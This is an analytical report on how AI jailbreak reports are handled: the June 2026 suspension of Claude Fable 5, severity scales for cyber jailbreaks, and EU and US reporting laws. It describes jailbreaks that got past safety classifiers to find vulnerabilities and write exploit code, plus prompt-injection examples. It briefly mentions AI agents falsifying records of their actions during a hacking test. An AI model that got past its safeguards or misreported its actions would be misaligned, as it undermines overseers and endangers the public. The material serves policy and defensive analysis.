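These cases are not a fair sample of what happens to reports. Bounty agreements can bind finders to secrecy even after a repair, so many routine successes stay unpublished, while a finder whom the developer ignored has both the freedom and the motive to complain. Suppose developers repair 60 of every 100 reported flaws, and finders publish a tenth of the repaired cases and half of the others. The public would then see 6 repairs and 20 failures, and would conclude that developers repair only 23 per cent of reported flaws. These proportions are invented, but the distortion could easily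 be that large.

Other influences have the opposite effect. Developers announce repairs that reflect well on them, and security companies publish impressive findings to attract customers. If a finder never learns where to send a report, no case is recorded. Confidentiality agreements hide failures, such as a flaw that a developer acknowledged but left unrepaired for a year. It is therefore impossible to say whether the published record makes developers look better or worse than they are.

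A finder's complete list of reports would avoid some of this selection. Mindgard's *Disclosures* comes close. It counts 156 vulnerabilities reported to 24 vendors, which accepted 132 and patched 98. This repair rate of 63 per cent should rise, because some reports are still under embargo. However, Mindgard compiled the figures itself, and the listed entries are mostly ordinary software bugs in tools for building and running AI, such as Nvidia's and Microsoft's. The figures suggest that vendors of AI software handle conventional reports reasonably well. No developer or finder has published a comparable count for jailbreaks and prompt injections, so their repair rate is unknown.

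## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the severity scales that followed

One jailbreak report from June 2026 left a much fuller public record than most because it ended with a leading AI model going offline worldwide. The parties mainly disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and they had no common scale for judging it. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have since each drafted a severity scale.

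### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

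On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers used a certain way of prompting Fable 5 to get past its safeguards and have it identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit the vulnerability. But Axios' sources described the finding as access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security. At least five other companies, which Axios does not name, also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

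Officials spoke with Anthropic for hours early on Friday but failed to persuade it to withdraw the model, one official told Axios. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At about 5.30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls, which restrict the foreign people and countries that may receive a technology. The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

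On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fable 5 had been available for a little over three days before its suspension, and was then offline for about 18.

### Who knew about the flaw, and when

Under coordinated disclosure, Amazon would have told Anthropic first, since only Anthropic could repair Fable 5's safeguards. It is unclear from Anthropic's and Axios' accounts whether Amazon did. Anthropic's account begins when the government became aware of the report, and Axios' begins with Amazon's call. The earliest contact with Anthropic in either account is the conversation with officials early on Friday, some hours after that call. A person familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated. If it did, Anthropic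 knew something about the finding before the order, but it is unclear from the complaint for how long.

The two sides also describe Friday differently. The Anthropic source said the government gave no details of the "national security threat" in the 1 p.m. call, which is odd if officials had already spent hours discussing it with the company. Both statements could be true if the two conversations involved different people, or if the officials had asked for a withdrawal without sharing the report. By the time Anthropic's leaders spoke to the administration about the export rules, they knew enough about the jailbreak to argue that it was simple and worked on other models.

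Amazon's statement to Axios does not settle who contacted whom. A spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. This suggests that the government approached Amazon, but Axios' sources say that Amazon made the call.

A finder can tell a government about a flaw and still follow coordinated disclosure. CISA regularly coordinates cases, and a finder has good reason to involve such a body if the vendor does not respond or if people are in immediate danger. But a coordinator normally gives the vendor time to repair the flaw. In this case, less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the order.

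### How serious was the jailbreak?

The officials mainly complained that Anthropic would neither fix the flaw nor withdraw the model. The person familiar with the government's thinking said the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had done either, and called the company overconfident. An administration official added that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the bar Mythos had set.

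Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had not given anyone access to Mythos-level abilities. It tested weaker models on the same material, and many of them, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. This is good evidence because anyone with the report and access to those models can repeat the test.

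Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She said the researchers had asked the questions an ordinary defender would ask, and that defenders need models to answer them. Moussouris is well qualified to judge, though she received the report from Anthropic, not Amazon or the government.

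Anthropic also argues that Fable 5's classifiers had blocked more than they needed to. It deliberately sets them to stop any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, including many that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak unlocked only behaviour within this margin, not the dangerous behaviour the margin is meant to guard against.

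That argument works well for finding vulnerabilities but less well for the exploit code. In July Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block. In it, Anthropic rates finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find as low-risk and exploit development as high-risk, and says it aims to block the automatic generation of exploits. A defender may well need a harmless demonstration to prove that a vulnerability is real, but Anthropic's description of the reported behaviour as only routine defensive work is hard to reconcile with this list.

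The officials may have worried that a jailbreak producing one borderline answer could be refined to produce worse ones, which Anthropic could not rule out within hours. Researchers from CAISI, the government's testing centre, later tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they found them "extraordinarily strong", which counts against that worry, although this is Anthropic's summary of their view.

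Even if the officials were right to be worried, an export control was a poor remedy. Criminals who are US citizens can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals can. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users already faced fewer safeguards, so a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was little evidence of the danger from Mythos 5. Partners who used Mythos 5 for defence lost access to it for at least two weeks. If the order also kept some of Anthropic's foreign engineers away from Fable 5, it may have slowed the repair.

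The parties could have tried something between a complete shutdown and no action. Fable 5's classifiers already send blocked requests to an older model, so Anthropic could perhaps have sent that model every request about software vulnerabilities for a few days. This might have missed some attempts, since the jailbreak worked by getting past a classifier, but people could have kept using Fable 5 for other work. Neither account mentions that either side offered this.

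### The retrained classifier

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, published in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, states that CAISI independently verified the 99 per cent figure, but Anthropic claims only that CAISI tested the safeguards and thought them strong.

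The case is a rare example of how long such a repair takes. Nineteen days passed between Amazon's call and the announcement of the new classifier. That time included reviewing the report and working with the government, so the repair itself took at most nineteen days. It addressed one narrow technique, at a company that already had classifiers and could not sell its best model until it finished. Other developers would probably take longer.

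Anthropic gives no figure for variants of the technique. Variants matter most if the weakness is a design flaw, and there is some reason to think it is. Anthropic explains that legitimate security testing and an attack can involve exactly the same actions, and that the difference is who does the work and with whose permission. A classifier that processes only the conversation can't reliably determine either. Retraining moves the boundary between allowed and blocked requests, but some attackers will always be able to write what a defender would write. Checking who the user is would be a fuller remedy, and Anthropic plans to keep blocking high-risk security work until it can give access only to people it trusts.

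The repair also inconveniences honest users, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic does not say how many more. If, for illustration, one coding request in 100,000 used the technique and the new classifier wrongly blocked an extra one in 1,000, it would block about 100 harmless requests for every attack it stopped. The Resilient Cyber article describes one such block, which its author ran into while using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks.

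When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, which makes a mistaken block much less disruptive. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could reproduce Amazon's results, so an attacker may get much the same answer from it unless its own safeguards stop the request. If Anthropic is right that the answer was harmless, the new classifier mostly reassured the government and did little to reduce danger.

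The suspension probably disrupted users far more than the classifier will, since taking a model offline for even a few hours blocks as many requests as a classifier with a low refusal rate does in a year. Many users could switch to an older model, but a jailbreak would still have to be very serious to justify withdrawing a model for weeks.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic concluded that without an agreed way to describe severity, developers don't know which jailbreaks to treat as urgent and governments don't know when to act. In early July it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is developing the scale with Amazon, whose own report the scale might have settled, and with Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

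The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output that matches or greatly speeds up an expert and could have severe consequences. If the attacker needs expertise to tell the good answers from the bad ones, the score is lower.
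- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted finder keeps confidential scores 0.

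The sum of the scores determines the initial level. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a harmless SQL injection exercise from a common tutorial is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding points roughly amounts to multiplying dangers. If each point doubled the danger, a jailbreak with two points on one axis and three on another would be 2² × 2³ = 32 times as dangerous as one with none. But a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no danger, however easy it is to find and use. Adding a score of 0 would not reflect this, because the points from the other axes would still count. Anthropic therefore adds a rule that if capability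 gain is 0, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0.

Amazon's finding would probably have counted for little under Anthropic's severity scale, because weaker models could do the same. Anthropic lost the most from the June order, and it also wrote the rule that makes the finding minor. But the rule is sensible in its own right, so this doesn't mean that Anthropic designed the scale to vindicate itself.

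The scale would have given the parties something specific to test on 12 June. An independent body such as CAISI could have run the report's prompts on a few older models before the government acted. A positive result would have shown what the jailbreak had produced so far, but not what it might produce after refinement.

A finding's potential to become more serious can easily matter more than the severity demonstrated so far. Suppose each level is five times as serious as the one below, and a finding that looks like CJS-1 has a 5 per cent chance of turning into a CJS-4. If CJS-1 counts as 1, CJS-4 counts as 125, so the expected severity is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 125, or about 7.2. That is higher than the 5 for a certain CJS-2. The factor and the probability are invented, but the example shows why an official might reasonably not be satisfied with a low score for what the finder has demonstrated.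 It also shows why quick further testing is valuable, since testing can reduce the 5 per cent to almost nothing or reveal the larger danger.

### The score as a floor

Assessors may raise the initial level if they think the points understate the real danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising it: the jailbreak produces an especially dangerous output, such as a previously unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software; it combines with other open flaws to create a much greater danger; and it has no near-term fix because it exploits something fundamental.

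The lack of a near-term fix is the only part of the draft that deals directly with design flaws. The draft rightly treats them as more serious than bugs with the same immediate effect, because attackers can use them for longer. If two jailbreaks do equal harm each day, and developers need 10 days to repair one and 300 to repair the other, the second does 30 times as much harm in total.

Assessors will need to decide what counts as a fix, however. Resilient Cyber describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, published in June 2026, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If a fix had to be complete, no jailbreak would have one, and every finding above CJS-0 could qualify for a higher level. Raising the level is useful only if it depends on whether a good partial repair is possible soon. Vassilev's proof, as described, doesn't help determine that, because it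 doesn't show how much effort the remaining attacks take.

The draft does not require developers to raise a flaw's severity level, so a developer can acknowledge that a flaw will take a year to repair and still leave it at the initial level. A stricter rule would require a higher level whenever the developer can't name a date for an effective partial repair. This would also give the developer a reason to produce such a repair.

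Most severity levels also have no deadline. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It is also creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. But it has not promised when it will act on jailbreaks rated CJS-2 or CJS-3.

### Log4Shell at two dates

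Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in widely used logging software, made public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model could have found the vulnerability that month, when no other tool or model could, the attacker would have gained a way into a huge number of systems, unknown to their owners. The jailbreak would therefore have scored high on capability gain.

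If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same vulnerability in the same software, the capability gain is 0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and anyone can read about it. The scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model produces the same output in both cases, but the attacker gains something only in the first.

This is a reasonable way to measure what a jailbreak adds. It also means that a score is valid only for the date it was assigned, and that the assessor has to know what other tools can do at the time. This is easy for a well-known vulnerability, but for a new one the assessor has to try a range of other models, and the result may depend on how hard the assessor tries to get an answer from them.

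The score can also go up. Suppose a finder reports a way past a classifier that guards a weak model, and everything the model produces is already available elsewhere. The developer rates the flaw CJS-0 and leaves it unrepaired. A year later, the developer puts the same classifier in front of a much stronger model, and the old technique may now unlock abilities that no other tool offers. Developers should therefore keep a list of unrepaired flaws with low scores and test them again before each release.

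### The Frontier Model Forum's draft

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of its own scale for cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* notes that the scale strongly resembles Anthropic's and that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but it found no confirmation that either scale was based on the other. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. Kumari's *Explained* adds that the Forum will test the scale against different jailbreaks.

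The Forum divides the rating into severity, which consists of capability gain and capability scope, and likelihood, which consists of ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Each of the four components gets a score from 0 to 3. According to Tom's Hardware, the ends of the ranges have these meanings:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
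| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by an expert | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores add up to a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain is the most important component and sets upper and lower limits on the rest of the rating. For example, jailbreaking a model to knock a website offline gains an attacker little, because criminals already sell that service. The rating could be higher if the model did it better than they do. A 0 means that a company should deal with the jailbreak through its usual policies and security ratings, not that the jailbreak is harmless.

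The top and bottom scores for capability gain measure slightly different things. A weak model that loses all its safeguards performs like a model without safeguards, which suggests a 3, but if other tools can do everything it does, it should get a 0. The 0 clearly fits the purpose of the scale better, and the final version would be easier to apply if the top score also required an advantage over existing tools.

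### 0DIN's scale

0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme, had a scale before either of these drafts, and built it on different principles. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × R + 0.3 × F).

V is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, M is the share of tested models, and R is the share of tested subjects for which it works. F is the average quality of the forbidden output, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with an average quality of 80 per cent. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95.

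This scale is easier to reproduce than the others because the assessor mostly counts successes. It also covers more than cyberattacks. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes seven scoring attributes that cover illegal drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright.

The formula has no term for how much harm the output could do, though. Suppose a jailbreak is tested on ten models from five vendors. It works on only one model, cannot be used for any other subject, and produces perfect instructions for a biological weapon. Its score is 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0 + 0.3), or 3.65. A jailbreak that works on every model and two-thirds of the subjects, but gives answers of only 50 per cent quality, scores 7.5. The second is the more interesting discovery about AI models, but the first could be much more dangerous to the public.

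0DIN also requires a jailbreak to work on at least one model not made by xAI, Mistral or Cohere, because it considers that those developers' models break their own content policies too readily. This saves a bounty programme from paying for easy finds, but it would be a bad rule for deciding what to repair, since attackers are most likely to use those finds.

### Scoring one design flaw

In a hypothetical case, the classifier that guards a leading model has a design flaw that the developer can remove only by rebuilding the classifier, which will take a year. A specialist spends three months finding the flaw through an ordinary account and reports it confidentially. Exploiting it takes skilled prompting and many retries. Once an attempt succeeds, the model finds vulnerabilities that no other public tool can find, and it also writes malware, almost as well as it would without safeguards.

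| What the assessor considers | Anthropic's draft | Forum's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4, the top score | 3 |
| Range of attacks | High | 3 |
| Ease of use | Low | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 1 |
| No full repair for a year | Level may go up | No such rule reported |

The flaw scores 6 of 6 for severity and 2 of 6 for likelihood on the Forum's scale, a total of 8 of 12. The two scores of 1 are judgements, because Tom's Hardware describes only the ends of each range. Under Anthropic's draft, the flaw scores 0 for discovery because the search took months of specialist work and the finder has kept the result confidential. It scores slightly higher under the Forum's draft because the finder needed no special access or infrastructure.

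If somebody posts the technique online, ease of discovery rises to the maximum on both scales, and the Forum's total rises from 8 to 10. A flaw therefore scores lower when its finder keeps it confidential. That is reasonable as a description of today's risk, but it is a bad basis for deciding how fast to repair the flaw or how much to pay the finder, because it favours people who publish. It also assumes that nobody else will find the technique. Other groups independently discovered both the Spectre and Meltdown flaws while they were under embargo. A developer should score a confidential flaw by how hard it would be to find again, and treat the finder's silence as extra time for the repair.

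If the developer's quick patch blocks only the reported wording and variants still work, capability gain and range are unchanged, and so is the severity half of the Forum's rating. The developer could claim a lower likelihood only if it had shown that variants are harder to find or use. Rescoring the flaw after each patch would make it much harder to present a narrow patch as a full repair.

### Developers as their own graders

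Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers score jailbreaks themselves and gain by understating them, because they like to advertise models that withstand outside testing. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own scoring systems, and favours putting an independent body in charge. Its author acknowledges a bias, because he helped found one of the alternatives, the security organisation OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System. That system covers flaws in AI agents and poisoned training data as well as jailbreaks.

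Anthropic's rule that nobody may lower the initial level gives less protection than it seems to, since the developer also chooses the points that determine that level. The choice between 0 and 1 for capability gain is especially important because a 0 ends the scoring, while a 1 allows all the points from the other axes to count. A developer that wants a low result only has to find another tool and apply a loose standard for whether it does roughly the same thing.

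A competitor or an unfriendly government could also use a high severity score to get a product off the market, and a finder might want one for a larger reward. Scores should therefore be easy to check, whoever assigns them. Anthropic did this fairly well when it named the models that had reproduced Amazon's results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their scoring rules and let finders appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and the published statistics would include every such decision.

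### Flaws that several developers share

Moving baselines cause a particular problem for transferable flaws. Suppose two equally capable models have the same design flaw, and a jailbreak gets the same dangerous help from both. Each developer can say that its model adds nothing, because attackers can get the help from the other model. Both then score the flaw at 0, although attackers would lose the help if both developers repaired it.

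Each developer's claim is true on its own, since one repair does little while the other model remains vulnerable. But the two repairs should not be scored separately. For a transferable flaw, the assessor should compare what attackers can do with the jailbreak to what they could do if every affected developer had repaired the flaw. Capability gain would then be high, and the developers would have good reason to act together. If an open-weight model with the same ability is already on people's computers, the baseline really is higher, because nobody can withdraw that model.

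0DIN's scale tends the opposite way because it gives a jailbreak more points for each additional vendor it affects. This is more useful for deciding which reports to pass on to other developers. The Forum could adopt this measure and keep capability gain by asking finders which models they have tested and scoring those models together.

### Where the model is used

The same jailbreak can have very different effects on a customer-service chatbot and on an agent that controls a company's servers. Resilient Cyber therefore wants a severity scale to consider which systems a model can reach and what it can do there without approval. According to Kumari, Microsoft similarly wants companies to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreaking technique alone.

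Software security has had the same difficulty with CVSS. According to Resilient Cyber, CISA has stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies because they do not show whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or can even reach it. The jailbreak scales at least estimate how easily attackers could find and use a technique. A developer that hosts its own model can also search its logs for actual use, and that evidence should count for more than a guess about how easy the technique is to find.

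The developer can't know every setting in which customers have deployed its model, so it can provide only the general part of the assessment, and each customer would have to add the rest. Resilient Cyber doubts that most will, since most companies never adjusted CVSS scores to their own circumstances either. A warning that lists which permissions make a jailbreak dangerous would probably help them more than a severity score.

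### Beyond cyberattacks

Both drafts cover only help with cyberattacks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave call for similar work on other catastrophic risks. The four axes would fit biological weapons reasonably well, but capability gain would be much harder to measure. Anthropic could run the same software test on eight models and see whether each exploit worked. Assessors can't responsibly check instructions for making a pathogen by following them, so they have to rely on experts who read the answers.

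A mistaken 0 would also be more dangerous in biology, where defenders may have no equivalent of a software patch. A scale for biology should therefore require stronger evidence, such as agreement among several experts who do not work for the developer, before scoring stops at 0.

Prompt injection fits the drafts even less well. An email that tricks an assistant into forwarding its owner's files doesn't teach the attacker anything about hacking, so an assessor who looked only for expert-level help would give it a 0 for capability gain. The harm comes from the permissions the owner gave the assistant. A scale for prompt injection would have to start with what the attacker can make the system do, to whom, and whether the victim can undo it.

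## Legal duties and proposals for a shared reporting centre

These severity scales do not require a developer to tell anyone about a jailbreak. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report some events to a public authority, but these duties nearly always apply only after harm or an attack has occurred. They therefore usually don't cover a design flaw that a researcher finds before any attacker does.

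### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act contains two duties to report a "serious incident". Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants. They must report to the national authority where the incident occurred as soon as they establish at least a reasonable likelihood that their system caused it. They have at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives a limit of ten days if the incident may have caused a death. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027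 at the earliest, so Article 73 will probably have little effect before then.

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Their developers must report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (European Commission, 2025) does not cover this reporting duty, although it is the one that matters most for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

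Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the Act's definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. These include death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A flaw that nobody has exploited does not meet this definition, so the recruiter who discovers that a CV-scoring system follows instructions in hidden text has no serious incident to report until the flaw causes harm.

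Recital 115 of the Act lists the circumvention of safety measures, which includes jailbreaking, among the threats that developers should consider in their cybersecurity. Developers of the most capable models are thus expected to defend against jailbreaks, but not to report each one they learn about.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies details that Article 55 lacks. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. A first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. Updates follow every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious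 Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The five-day category could cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But Latham & Watkins find that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting a serious incident, so developers have some room to decide that a breach was not serious.

The AI Office may still learn of an unexploited flaw through the report that signatories give it on each model, which explains why the model's risks are acceptable. Signatories must update this report if they have reason to believe that the explanation no longer holds. A developer that relied on a classifier to justify releasing a model, and then learned that the classifier had a serious design flaw, would probably have to disclose the flaw in an update. This safeguard is useful, but only the regulator receives the update, and the developer is the first to judge whether its own explanation still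 holds.

### Exploited vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices, and its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Both go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Its final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. This deadline suits an ordinary bug, but a design flaw might take years to fix, and the final report would not be due until after that.

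An attack on a coding agent that customers install on their computers would probably count. A jailbreak of a chatbot on a website is a harder case, because the Act mainly covers products that companies supply to customers and defines exploitation as something an attacker does without the system owner's permission. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot has permission to use it, but not to jailbreak it.

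Manufacturers may report unexploited vulnerabilities voluntarily. From December 2027, they must also tell a component's maker about any vulnerability they find in it. If a language model counts as a component, a company that discovers its email assistant obeying planted instructions will have to tell the model's developer. This duty comes closer than the other laws to requiring disclosure of an unexploited design flaw. The report would go only to that developer, even if competitors' models had the same weakness.

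### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: injury from tampering with or stealing a model's parameters, injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

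Under these definitions, California's law might have covered the Hugging Face breach, because the agents were taking a hacking test and some of them falsified records of their actions. It probably did not cover the Medicare breach, since nobody was hurt. If it had, OpenAI's 30-day delay would have been twice the 15-day limit, but the report would have gone to California and Australia would still not have been told.

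New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have required them to report a critical failure of technical controls if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak of a model's biological safeguards might have met that test before anyone misused it. Later amendments brought the definitions close to California's and largely removed this possibility.

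| Legal text | Who reports | To whom | First deadline | Must they report an unexploited design flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | 2–15 days | No |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Developers of the most capable models | EU AI Office | 2–15 days | No, but they may have to update the model report |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and devices | National response team and ENISA | 24 hours | No, but they must warn a component's maker from December 2027 |
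| SB 53 | Developers of very large models | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Probably not |
| US executive order, section 2(d) | Nobody is obliged to | Voluntary clearinghouse | None | No |

A reporting duty that applies only after harm occurs can discourage developers from searching their logs for misuse, because they may find something they have to report. A duty to report a few of the worst unexploited flaws would weaken the incentive not to look. It could apply, for example, when a universal jailbreak gives expert-level help with mass-casualty weapons and the developer has no effective partial repair after 30 days. It would not cover thousands of minor jailbreaks. Legislators would, however, need a severity scale applied by someone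 other than the developer.

### The American clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gives the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, check that reported ones are real, set priorities for repair and help distribute patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) confirms that the order creates no mandatory reporting.

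The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. Its main task is to deal with the many vulnerabilities that AI models find in ordinary software. A gap in a sandbox would fit that task, because a sandbox is software. But the order does not define "software vulnerabilities", and it is doubtful that the term covers a model that will explain how to make a nerve agent.

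A jailbreak report could still reach some of the same people. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Gold Eagle receives reports through VINCE, the platform on which CERT/CC coordinates disclosure. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* reports that submissions open a case in VINCE if they meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure. The FLARE-AI form can also send reports to CERT/CC. The government could therefore cover safeguards without building another platform, by announcing that it accepts jailbreak reports and hiring people who can assess them.

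Hiring may be the harder part. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC lacks the funding for enough analysts to run a programme of this size. In a hypothetical case where 100 reports arrive each week and the analysts can handle 80, the backlog after half a year is 520 reports, and a new one waits six and a half weeks. That delay would use up half of a 90-day embargo before any developer heard of the flaw. The centre would also need chemists and biologists to read the AI answers in jailbreak reports.

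Some critics see no need for the clearinghouse. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, thinks the private sector is already doing the job well and would rather rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and Chainguard have each started a project to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, expects finders to keep going to the vendor first and to use the clearinghouse when a flaw needs national coordination. Transferable flaws fit the second case because no single vendor is the right place to start.

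### Legal risk to outside researchers

None of these reporting laws gives an outside researcher general permission to test a model. Jailbreaking usually violates a developer's terms of use, so the developer can close the researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. In the United States, a researcher may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Section 4 of the June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing this law against people who use AI to break into computers. The order has no exception for research, though someone who only types prompts into their own account is an unlikely target.

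Since 2022, the US Justice Department has directed prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing researchers. It also concerns security flaws, so it is unclear whether it covers testing a chatbot for racist advice or help with a pathogen.

Copyright law is another possible obstacle. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the US Copyright Office recommends exemptions. In October 2024 it recommended against one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI, and the Librarian of Congress followed its advice. The Office acknowledged that such research was important, but concluded that an exemption would not remove the researchers' difficulties, which came mainly from companies'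 control of their platforms, including their ability to ban accounts.

The decision's harm to researchers is limited because the Office doubted that many of the techniques at issue, including ordinary prompting, were circumvention at all, and an older exemption for good-faith security research remains in force. Until the next round of exemptions, due in October 2027, researchers depend mostly on promises from the companies. In January 2026 the bug bounty platform HackerOne published a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt, but a promise from one company does not protect a researcher against another.

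The European code contains a stronger promise. Signatories agree not to take legal or technical action against independent evaluators who respect certain limits and follow the developer's disclosure policy. That policy can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless publishing would materially increase a systemic risk or a similar reason makes a longer delay necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the code, yet their biology bounties require secrecy with no end date. The exception probably covers the full method of a biological jailbreak, but it is a much less convincing reason to withhold the fact that someone found one and the developer repaired it.

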